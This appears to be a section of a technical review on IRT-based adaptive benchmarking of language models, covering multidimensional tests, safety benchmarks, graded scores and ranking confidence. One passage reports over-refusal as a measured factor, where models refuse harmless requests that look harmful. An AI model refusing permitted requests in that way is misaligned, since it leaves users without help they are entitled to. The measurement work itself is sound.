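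The rank distances in Fluid Benchmarking are stronger evidence than agreement with full-bank ability, because predicting something outside the bank is a harder test. Li and colleagues made similar checks on ability scoring by splitting each benchmark into random halves and ranking the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.981 when they were ranked by ability. On the other four benchmarks, ranking by ability raised the correlation by between 0.002 and 0.011.

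The gains were much larger between related benchmarks. When models were ranked by ability instead of accuracy, the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics rose from 0.504 to 0.738, and the correlation between MMLU's two chemistry subjects rose from 0.439 to 0.904. For the chemistry correlation to rise that much, ability and accuracy must rank the models noticeably differently in at least one of the two subjects, and it would be useful to know which items cause this. These checks used every available item, so they support scoring by ability but don't show whether choosing items adaptively adds anything.

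### Ability and accuracy answer different questions

Two models in the ATLAS study each answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly but had ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the hard items and the other on the easy ones. Someone who wants to know which model has more of the underlying skill may prefer the ability scores, but which items a model got right matters little if its users ask questions like those in the benchmark.

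Ability scoring gives little weight to items that don't follow the general trend, but sometimes those items measure what the benchmark was designed to test. Hofmann and colleagues found this when they first fitted one ability to all six benchmarks. The TruthfulQA accuracy of Amber-6.7B fell during training, yet its estimated ability on that benchmark rose. The fit had emphasised the TruthfulQA items that moved with general skill, which hid the model's growing tendency to repeat falsehoods. They then fitted each benchmark separately.

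Ability and accuracy scores usually rank models similarly. Li and colleagues stress that 23% to 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but ten places is about 0.3% of a list of over 3,000 models.

An evaluator can also predict accuracy without a response model. Bowyer and colleagues use the records of earlier models to fit a regression that predicts the full score from answers to a fixed subset, with each item as a variable. They use kernel ridge regression, which can weight pairs of answers as well as single ones and penalises large weights to avoid overfitting a small sample. They build the subset one item at a time, favouring items whose results carry much information about the full score and little about the items already chosen.

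With 30 earlier models and subsets of 5% of each benchmark, this method predicted full scores better than gp-IRT and metabench did. Much of the improvement came from the regression, which also made predictions from the Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks subsets more accurate. The method performed poorly when it had very few earlier models to learn from. All seven methods in the main comparison choose their items in advance, so the study doesn't compare regression with adaptive testing. This kind of regression also requires every model to answer the same items, which an adaptive test can't guarantee.

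### Results on benchmarks with room for improvement

The benchmarks in the ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking studies are old and nearly saturated for strong models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) made the same three-way comparison on six safety benchmarks. On three of these (AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP), none of the tested models scored above 95%. The WMDP biology questions test knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the study counts a correct answer as unsafe.

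For each benchmark, they held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and compared each short test's ranking of the ten with their ranking by full-benchmark safety score. They repeated this over 70 to 100 random splits. Because the full-benchmark score is a plain average, the comparison doesn't favour ability scoring. The table shows the average rank correlations at the length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the correlations at the last length they tried.

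| Benchmark | Items given | Random items, safety score | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 6 of 5,694 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

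Ability scoring did not improve results for random items here, and on WMDP it made the ranking worse. In Fluid Benchmarking, it gave most of the improvement in rank distance. The different targets may explain this. Ability scores seem to help predict performance on a second benchmark, but when the target is the average on the full benchmark, the plain average of a random sample is already a good estimate.

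Adaptive selection helped greatly on AIR-Bench and slightly on WMDP, but on SafetyBench it did worse than random sampling in longer tests. At 19 items, its correlation on SafetyBench was about 0.71, against 0.46 for random sampling. Random sampling reached 0.90 with roughly 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. The calibration used only 19 models for 11,435 items, so many of the items that looked most discriminating probably weren't. The same item parameters gave a correlation of 0.97 when the items were chosen at random, which suggests that the selection rule caused more of the problem than the scoring did.

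Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much item discrimination varies within a benchmark before choosing an adaptive test, because an adaptive test can select the few very discriminating items. In their own results, this variation was a weak guide to whether adaptive selection helped. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafety, where adaptive selection helped a lot, and SafetyBench had the second-highest variation.

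A correlation of 0.90 is also a lenient standard for ten models. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down the ranking would still give 0.94. The 99.9% saving that the study reports for AIR-Bench therefore comes with only a rough ordering. On that benchmark, the adaptive test reached 0.91 with six items and 0.94 with 38. Well-chosen fixed subsets did nearly as well. The best, a simplified version of Anchor Points, reached 0.89 and 0.95, and a method that added whichever item most reduced the summed standard errors of the training models reached 0.88 and 0.95. With 38 items, random selection reached 0.93.

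In their October 2026 survey, Ling and colleagues likewise conclude that random sampling can compete with more complex methods, especially when new models differ greatly from those used to choose the items. They recommend comparing every method with random or stratified samples at the same budget, and reporting how much results vary between runs. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) explains that random subsets often reproduce full-benchmark results well on average, but one draw can be much worse than another, which matters because an evaluator normally uses only one.

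There are still few direct comparisons on harder material. The survey lists 21 adaptive item-selection methods, most of them for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Only one is for coding agents, whose tasks can be expensive enough that saving a few dozen runs would matter.

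## Tests that measure several abilities

The adaptive tests compared so far estimate a single ability, θ. If a bank covers several skills, such a test tends to measure the dominant skill and neglect the rest. Suppose a bank has 900 algebra questions and 100 history questions, and the two skills are unrelated. Because most of the answers are to algebra questions, a one-ability calibration fits the data best when θ tracks algebra skill. The history answers then depend little on θ, so the history questions get discriminations near zero and the maximum-information rule almost never selects them. The test ends with a small standard error (SE) for θ but hardly any evidence about history.

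The standard error does not reflect this, because it measures the uncertainty about θ, whatever mixture of skills θ represents. An evaluator can either model several abilities or require the test to cover every topic.

### A response model with two abilities

The multidimensional two-parameter model gives each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

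A pure algebra question has a₂ = 0, while a question about the history of algebra might have positive values for both a₁ and a₂. The number d sets how hard the item is overall. With only one ability, d equals the discrimination times the difficulty.

In this model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. If a₁ and a₂ are both 1, a language model with abilities of 2 and −2 has the same chance of success as one with both abilities at 0. That is unrealistic for a task that needs both abilities.

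An item's information is now a matrix:

I(θ) = P(1 − P) × [a₁², a₁a₂; a₁a₂, a₂²]

The semicolon separates the two rows. The entries a₁² and a₂² measure the information about each ability, and a₁a₂ reflects how hard it is to tell from one answer which ability produced it. The matrices of separate items add up, and the inverse of their sum approximates the variances and covariance of the ability estimates.

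### D-optimal selection

To rank items, the software has to reduce each matrix to a single number. The D-optimal rule selects the item that maximises the determinant of the summed matrix, which makes the region of plausible abilities as small as possible. The main alternative, A-optimality, minimises the sum of the variances. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* credits the D-optimal rule to Segall and A-optimality to van der Linden.

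A single answer can't determine two abilities, so after one item the determinant is zero whichever item the software chose. The Bayesian version in *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* avoids this by adding the information in the prior. The rule then amounts to picking the item with the largest

gain = P(1 − P) × (a₁²V₁ + 2a₁a₂C + a₂²V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the current variances of the two abilities, and C is their covariance. An item gets a high score if it discriminates on an ability whose estimate is still uncertain.

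The table applies the rule to four items with d = 0. The prior treats the abilities as unrelated, each with a variance of 1. For simplicity, both ability estimates stay at 0, so the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly.

| Item | a₁ (algebra) | a₂ (history) | Gain at the start | Gain after Algebra 1 | Gain after Algebra 1 and History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 | used | used |
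| Algebra 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| History | 0 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | used |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

A one-ability test of algebra would give the two algebra items first, leaving an SE of 0.62 for algebra and 1.00 for history. The D-optimal rule also starts with Algebra 1. That item halves the variance for algebra and therefore the gain from Algebra 2, so the rule selects History next. The SEs are then 0.71 for algebra and 0.82 for history.

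If the abilities are correlated, an answer about one also gives information about the other. With a prior correlation of 0.8, the answer to Algebra 1 reduces the variance for history from 1 to 0.68 before the model has answered any history questions. The mixed item then has the largest gain. *Working mechanism of a multidimensional computerized adaptive test for fatigue*, which concerns patients with arthritis, reports that multidimensional tests can match or exceed the precision of one-ability tests with about a third fewer items. But if a language model has an unusual profile, such as being strong in algebra but weak in history, the prior inflates its history score until it has answered enough history questions.

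The D-optimal rule can also delay the end of a test. Paap and Braeken, in an abstract for *PROMIS® Health Organization (PHO) 2020 Conference Toward Patient-Centered Care*, point out that item selection usually optimises one overall measure of precision, while the stopping rule requires a certain precision for each ability. Suppose the test above stops once the SE is 0.8 or lower for both abilities. After Algebra 1 and History, only the SE for history is still too high. The mixed item would lower it to 0.76 and end the test, but the D-optimal rule selects Algebra 2, which leaves it at 0.82.

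An evaluator may want to measure only some of the abilities a test draws on, such as mathematics but not reading in a set of story problems. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* studies a weighted version of A-optimality for this purpose, which minimises the variances of the intended abilities plus a small multiple of the variances of the others. The other abilities keep some weight because a model's mathematical ability can't be estimated well from story problems without any information about its reading.

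### An agent tested again and again

In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, Yining She and Lei Lin compared multidimensional selection with simpler methods on an analytics agent, a language model with tools for answering questions about data. Tens of thousands of people use the agent each month, and its developers retest it as they change its model, prompts and tools. A full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours.

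She and Lin had results from 574 runs over 52 days. They calibrated the items on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tried out the short tests on the rest. The test-takers were successive configurations of one agent, not different language models. The adaptive tests used p-IRT to convert ability estimates into pass rates. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

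| Questions | Random sample | One-ability adaptive | Fixed subset | Multidimensional adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 10.94 | 7.57 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 6.46 | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

She and Lin built the fixed subset by sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into equal layers and taking the middle question from each. The one-ability adaptive test was worse than random sampling at every length up to 75 questions. The multidimensional test had the lowest error in every row, and a random sample would need about 180 questions to match the error of a 100-question multidimensional test.

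She and Lin attribute the improvement to the additional abilities, since D-optimal selection can choose questions about abilities that the run has not yet covered. However, their one-ability test used the Rasch model, which holds discrimination constant, while their multidimensional model let it vary, and this difference may account for some of the improvement. The study didn't include a one-ability test with varying discriminations, which would separate the two effects.

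The multidimensional test's advantage over fixed subsets also depends on how the subset is chosen. She and Lin also built a subset by grouping questions with similar past results and taking one from each group. With 50 questions, this subset had an error of 2.77 points, slightly below the multidimensional test's 2.81, and ranked the runs better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.91. With 200 questions, its error was 2.12 points, more than twice that of the multidimensional test.

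She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed in the previous week. Even when the agent ran 69% of the questions, the average error was 1.54 points. The rankings were affected much less than the scores, probably because outdated results shift the scores of neighbouring runs in the same direction.

### Why the team deployed fixed subsets

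Although the multidimensional test was more accurate, the team deployed the subsets stratified by difficulty, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. At 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points with the stratified subset, compared with 1.03 with the multidimensional test.

The main reasons for preferring a fixed subset to an adaptive test were practical. The evaluation system runs questions in parallel, but an adaptive test needs each result before choosing the next question. If each question took the agent two minutes, 100 questions in sequence would take longer than the present full run. A fixed subset also has a workload known in advance and needs no separate record of ability for each run. Because every run uses the same questions, developers can see which ones the agent no longer answers correctly after a change.

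She and Lin also applied the subsets, without recalibration, to 299 runs from five other agent families. The error at 200 questions was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples. When they calibrated on only 14 runs from a single day, the error at 200 questions on the original agent was 1.41 points. They didn't check whether the multidimensional test, whose item parameters are harder to estimate, would transfer as well.

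None of this measures how often a short test would miss a harmful change, which is what developers most need to know before a release. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes and occasionally running the full benchmark to check the estimates.

### What safety benchmarks have in common

The developers of the production agent wanted only a pass rate, so they didn't need to name the abilities, but in safety testing it matters what each ability represents. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of eight benchmarks, then looked for common factors in the scores of 134 models on these eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

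The first factor is refusal strictness. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher by answering harmless requests that look harmful. OR-Bench-Hard's correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. The second factor, truthfulness, links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to the first.

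The third factor, contextual harm, is based on AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings in the answer, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The statistical criteria differed on whether to keep two factors or three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two.

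A single safety score can reward a model for refusing everything. It is also hard to estimate from a short test when models that do well on one part tend to do badly on another. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised the correlation to 0.96. Although the reversed average measures strictness well, it is a poor measure of what most developers want because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests. Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately is better than using either average.

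The study's adaptive tests of single benchmarks each measured one ability. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. These tests used 97% to 99% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. With 25 items, the reduction in error fell to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items, random samples did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

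Combining benchmarks in one short test made the ranking for TruthfulQA less accurate. A fixed test of truthfulness alone recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.73, but the correlation fell to 0.60 when the same number of items was spread across all eight benchmarks.

The concurrent study by Spagliardi and colleagues also fitted one ability for each of its six benchmarks. These ability estimates can separate models with almost equal safety scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models behaved safely on more than 95% of the items, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimates at the top of that range depend on very few answers, since a score of 99.9% means one unsafe response in 1,000.

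A single ability score can also hide a specific weakness. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, so the six adaptive items that roughly ranked the models can't show whether a model is seriously weak in a category they left out. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. They suggest multidimensional models as a next step.

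### Profiles of named skills

Answers alone don't determine which skill each estimated ability represents. For example, in the two-ability model, replacing algebra and history with their sum and difference, and adjusting the discriminations to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying in advance which skills each question requires.

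One study used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, then grouped the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. Human annotators accepted about 84% of a sample of the assignments. A neural network then estimated 100 skill levels for each of 3,811 language models, with each question depending only on its assigned skills. When the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the estimates for a given skill correlated with the earlier ones at 0.96 on average. For a comparison method with unnamed abilities, the correlation was about zero, and rotating the abilities to match as well as possible raised it to no more than 0.43.

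The software starts each new model's test from the average profile of earlier models. Because the prior treats skills as correlated, an answer about one skill also changes the estimates of the others. The software selects the question with the highest value of P(1 − P) times the number of skills the question requires. Arda and colleagues tried this on 200 models left out of the training. The table shows the average error in predicted benchmark scores, in percentage points, and the average correlation between each skill's estimates and those based on all 7,618 available answers.

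| Answers | Error, random | Error, adaptive | Skill agreement, random | Skill agreement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | none | none |
| 10 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Answers to ten adaptively chosen questions predicted benchmark scores as accurately as answers to 50 random ones, and 20 adaptive questions did as well as 100 random ones. The error was still 4.2 points with all 7,618 answers, so the first ten adaptive questions gave about half of the possible reduction in error.

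The individual skill estimates were much less reliable. Ten questions can't test 100 skills separately, so most of a profile at that stage comes from the prior. Even after 100 adaptive answers, the agreement was only 0.53. An evaluator could use such a short test to predict overall scores, but not to conclude that a model is weak in a particular skill, such as organic chemistry.

The selection rule may also leave some skills poorly measured, because it doesn't account for how uncertain each skill estimate still is. Unlike the D-optimal rule, it can keep choosing questions about skills that are already well measured. Arda and colleagues compared adaptive and random selection using the same 100-skill model, but didn't include an adaptive test with one ability. Their results therefore show the benefit of adaptive selection, but not of modelling many skills instead of one ability.

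### Content balancing

Content balancing is a simpler way to avoid neglecting topics. It keeps the one-ability model but sets the share of questions each topic receives. Before each question, the software finds the topic furthest below its intended share and selects the most informative unused question from that topic. This requires questions to be labelled by topic.

Designers can also combine balancing with multidimensional selection. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* describes a test of suicide risk that covers 14 domains. The test begins with the D-optimal item from each domain, then selects items from any domain until it meets a stopping rule. This ensures that every domain is assessed, but each session has at least 14 questions.

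Topics can have unequal influence on a one-ability score even when quotas give them the same number of questions. Suppose a test asks ten algebra questions with a discrimination of 2 and ten history questions with a discrimination of 0.5, all with difficulty equal to the model's ability. Algebra supplies 94% of the information. If history is supposed to count for half, the evaluator has to score the topics separately and average the scores.

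In the safety tests, Spagliardi and colleagues also tried balancing items by difficulty instead of topic. They compared a fixed subset of the most informative items, chosen regardless of difficulty, with one drawn equally from four difficulty levels. On SafetyBench, where adaptive selection had failed, balancing raised the correlation with the full ranking from 0.68 to 0.84 with 68 items, and from 0.82 to 0.91 with more than 3,000. It lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 on SimpleSafety with 20 items, and from 0.88 to 0.84 on AIR-Bench with six. Balancing seems to help most when the item parameters are unreliable, because it limits how much a bad calibration can distort the selection.

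### When more abilities don't help

Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, is the main counterexample to the production study. It reports that multidimensional models gave worse results than a separate ability for each benchmark. The paper's more detailed account shows only that, within each benchmark, models with two to five abilities did not fit the data consistently better than a model with one. It gives no figures for adaptive tests based on those models.

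The difference from the production study may come from the questions and the amount of calibration data. A benchmark such as HellaSwag consists of one kind of task, so a second ability may explain little. With five abilities, each item has five discriminations and a value of d, so for HellaSwag's 10,042 items, about 60,000 parameters would have to be estimated from the answers of 102 language models. The production study had 287 calibration runs for 519 questions, though many of those runs must have been very similar.

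Smits, Paap and Böhnke (2018) warn in *Some recommendations for developing multidimensional computerized adaptive tests for patient-reported outcomes* that multidimensional methods are harder to apply than one-ability methods. Before running any adaptive test, an evaluator can check whether the effort is worthwhile by comparing how well statistical models with different numbers of abilities predict the answers of language models left out of the calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for their eight safety benchmarks together. The log-likelihood of the held-out answers rose by 14,718 with a second ability, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth.

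## Graded scores and rankings of several models

The tests described so far score every answer as right or wrong, which doesn't suit summaries, translations or long explanations. Evaluators usually grade these on a scale, for example by measuring how closely a translation matches a reference translation, or by having another language model judge the answer. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır and colleagues extend adaptive testing to such scores and use the ability estimates to rank several models at once.

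### A response model for graded scores

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1. The expected score on an item, μ, follows the same curve as the chance of success in the Rasch model, and the actual score varies around μ according to a normal distribution with variance

σ² = k × μ(1 − μ)

The product μ(1 − μ) is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer that is correct with probability μ. Graded scores are therefore as noisy as right-or-wrong answers when k = 1, and less noisy when k is smaller. Balkır and colleagues estimate one k for each combination of dataset and scoring method, and their estimates are typically around 0.1.

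Calibration needs no iterative fitting. An item's difficulty is log((1 − p)/p), where p is the calibration models' average score on that item, so an average score of 0.3 gives a difficulty of 0.85. The software then estimates k by comparing the observed scatter of the scores with μ(1 − μ).

A normal distribution also allows impossible scores below 0 or above 1. The variance shrinks towards both ends, so these scores stay close to the permitted range, but they can still be common. With k = 0.1 and an expected score of 0.01, the distribution puts 38% of scores below 0. This matters little in an adaptive test, which avoids items with extreme expected scores.

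The Fisher information of a graded score has two terms:

I(θ) = μ(1 − μ)/k + (1 − 2μ)²/2

The first term comes from the level of the score. The second arises because the variance also depends on ability, so the scatter of the scores is itself evidence about θ. Balkır and colleagues leave the second term out. Since (1 − 2μ)² equals 1 − 4μ(1 − μ), the full formula can be rewritten as

I(θ) = μ(1 − μ) × (1/k − 2) + 1/2

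As long as k is below one half, this rises with μ(1 − μ), as the first term does, so both versions choose the same items. That was the case for eight of the nine combinations they tested. The omitted term is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the stated standard errors (SEs) too large, provided the response model is correct. On the ninth combination, including the term made the software select items with nearly certain scores, and ranking quality fell sharply.

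Another reason to leave out the second term is that it is real information only if the variance follows the formula, which it mostly doesn't in these data. For six of the nine combinations, the formula predicted the variance of the scores less well than a constant would have.

Graded items also stay informative over a wider range of ability than right-or-wrong items with high discrimination. With k = 0.1, a graded item has a peak information of 2.5, the same as a right-or-wrong item with a discrimination of 3.2. When ability is two units from the item's difficulty, the graded item provides 1.05 and the right-or-wrong item provides 0.02. Choosing the best-matched item should therefore matter less with graded scores.

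### Ranking by pairwise confidence

An evaluator who wants a ranking doesn't need the same precision for every model. If one model is far ahead, a rough estimate is enough to put it first, while two close rivals may need many more answers. The ranking procedure therefore watches the confidence in each ordering instead of each model's SE. The confidence that model i is better than model j is

P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ[(θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²)]

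where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a short warm-up, the software sorts the models by estimated ability and calculates this confidence for each pair of neighbours. If it is too low for some pair, one of the two models answers another item, selected by maximum information. Testing ends when all neighbours are separated or the budget runs out, and the procedure reports any remaining pairs as ties. Checking neighbours is enough, because the gap between two more distant models grows at least as fast as its standard error.

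An answer from either model in a pair makes the comparison more precise, so the software can choose the cheaper one. It picks the model with the highest value of

SE² / [(n + 1) × cost]

where n is the number of items the model has already answered. If all items are equally informative, one more answer reduces the squared SE by exactly SE²/(n + 1), so the formula gives the reduction in uncertainty per unit of cost.

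Suppose models A and B have each answered ten items, and each item provides an information of 2.5, so both ability estimates have an SE of 0.20. The estimates are 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B. The difference of 0.40 has an SE of 0.28, and the confidence that A is better is 92%, below a target of 95%. An answer from A costs five cents and one from B costs one cent. The formula gives 0.0007 for A and 0.0036 for B, so B answers the next item. If the estimates stay the same, B alone needs 11 more answers to bring the confidence to 95%, costing 11 cents. Testing both models equally would take only eight more answers but cost 24 cents.

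Testing only the cheap model, B, helps only to a limited extent, because the uncertainty about A remains. With a target of 97.5%, separating the two models by testing B alone would take more than 240 answers from B in total. The formula prevents this by switching to A once B has answered 23 items. The choice of target matters here because the paper's algorithm separates a pair at 95% confidence, while its text requires 97.5%, which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level.

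### Results on five datasets

Balkır and colleagues tested 21 models from six families on biomedical summaries for lay readers (BioLaySumm), summaries of government reports (GovReport), TruthfulQA, Turkish-to-English translation (FLORES) and detecting personal information in documents (Nemotron-PII). Some datasets had more than one scoring method, which gave nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. They repeatedly held out four models, calibrated on the other 17 and ranked the four with a total budget equivalent to 20 items per model. They then compared this ranking with the one from the full dataset.

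They compared the adaptive ranking with two alternatives at the same cost. One drew items at random, and the other gave every model the same items, chosen because their scores correlated most with total scores in the calibration group. The table shows Kendall's τ (the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) and how many pairs the adaptive method reported as ties.

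| Dataset and scoring method | Adaptive | Random | Fixed subset | Reported ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLaySumm, word overlap | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 13% |
| BioLaySumm, similarity of meaning | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 40% |
| BioLaySumm, readability | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 37% |
| GovReport, word overlap | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 18% |
| TruthfulQA, language-model judge | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 79% |
| TruthfulQA, similarity of meaning | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 98% |
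| FLORES, word overlap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 59% |
| FLORES, learned translation score | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Nemotron-PII, detection score | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 61% |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 51% |

The adaptive method used about 2% of the items. Four models form six pairs, so its average τ of 0.75 means that it put an average of 0.75 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.14 for random items and 0.87 for the fixed subset. The fixed subset did best on four of the nine combinations, as many as the adaptive method. Each row is based on only five groups of four models, so the average difference in τ of 0.04 between the adaptive method and the fixed subset could easily be chance.

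The random baseline was also weaker than it needed to be because it drew items separately for each model, so one model could receive harder items than another. Giving all four models the same random items would have removed much of that noise without any extra testing.

The small budget probably ended most of the tests before the confidence rule could. According to Balkır and colleagues, that rule alone would have stopped testing after roughly 30 to 100 items per model. They also gave every model in a group as many items as the adaptive method had given the group's most-tested model. This raised the average τ only from 0.75 to 0.78, while the adaptive method used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less. The gain was larger on one measure, the learned translation score, where τ rose from 0.67 to 0.87.

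The adaptive method's high-confidence rankings of model pairs were correct 99% of the time. But it reported about half of all pairs as ties, whereas confidence intervals from the full datasets left only 26% undecided. On Nemotron-PII, it reported 61% as ties, while the full data left only 7% undecided. A reported tie therefore often means that the test was too short, and isn't evidence that the two models are equally good.

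### New model families and the cost of calibration

A separate experiment calibrated the items on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. The average τ was 0.76 for the adaptive method, 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items. The fixed subset failed on both versions of TruthfulQA, where its τ was −0.27 and −0.33, compared with 0.57 and 0.87 for the adaptive method. An evaluator could not have detected this failure from the fixed subset's results.

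These averages make the fixed subset look less reliable than it was on most of the data. It matched or beat the adaptive method on six of the nine combinations, and its ranking was perfect on five of those six. On one of those five, the adaptive method scored only 0.33. With only three models, a τ of −0.33 means that two of the three pairs were in the wrong order. The experiment shows that a fixed subset can fail badly on new families, but three models are too few to tell how often this happens.

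The 2% figure excludes calibration, for which Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperature settings, the equivalent of 68 full evaluations. Each later test saves 98% of a full evaluation, so the savings offset the calibration runs after about 70 tests (68/0.98). A development team that tests many saved versions of a model can reach that number quickly. Calibrating at a single temperature would lower it to about 17.

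This calculation assumes that the evaluator would otherwise run the full dataset. A longer random sample, which needs no calibration, is a more demanding comparison. If a random 4% of the dataset ranked the models equally well, each adaptive test would save only 2% of a full evaluation, and it would take 3,400 tests to offset the calibration. The adaptive method is therefore much easier to justify when suitable calibration data already exist.

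### Many pairs and repeated checks

A ranking combines many comparisons, and each is a chance to make a mistake. If the models are equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly separating a pair, the chance of at least one false ordering among M models is roughly

1 − 0.95^(M − 1)

For five models, which have four pairs of neighbours, the chance of at least one false ordering is 18%, as Balkır and colleagues acknowledge. For 21 models it is 64%. Both figures assume the stricter of their two targets. If the software orders a pair once it reaches 95% confidence in either direction, two equal models have a 10% chance of a false ordering, and the figure for five models rises to 34%.

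The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among the comparisons. With four comparisons, each then needs about 62% more information to detect the same gap. Balkır and colleagues do not apply such corrections and warn that doing so could cancel much of the saving.

Checking the results after every answer raises the risk further, as it does in a pass-or-fail test of one model. Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that a single comparison at the 5% level produces a false positive about 14% of the time if someone checks it at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant difference.

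Khosravi and Huo (2026) found in *Rank Confidence Sequences* that correcting for the number of pairs doesn't protect whole rankings against the effect of repeated checking. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and applied standard methods that include this correction. The methods made a false statement in less than 4% of runs with one planned check, but in 30% to 51% of runs with 200 checks, depending on the statistical test.

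One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use Pocock's method from clinical trials, which applies the same stricter threshold at every check. With five checks, a difference must exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. Across 206 models that process images and text, they saved 80% of the evaluation cost by accepting an uncertainty of ±2.5 points. They don't correct for the number of pairs of models they compare.

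Khosravi and Huo offer a method that allows any number of checks and covers all the models at once. For each pair, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets, on each question, that model A will score higher than model B. If the gambler stakes a quarter of the money each time, the total grows by 25% when only A is right and shrinks by 25% when only B is right. When A is no better than B, the total can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 5%, however often someone checks. The full method combines the bets on all pairs to rule out whole orderings of the models. In the simulation with 200 checks, it produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

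That guarantee doesn't extend to adaptive tests, because the method needs all models to answer the same questions in a random order. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a method that can choose questions based on earlier answers, but it only estimates the accuracy of one model. It also requires every question to have some chance of selection at each step, which excludes the maximum-information rule because that rule always takes the most informative item. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

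*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models by human preference and uses language-model judges to supplement the human ratings. It gives joint confidence statements for the ranking when the evaluator chooses which models to compare based on earlier feedback. The method adapts the choice of models, not the choice of calibrated items.

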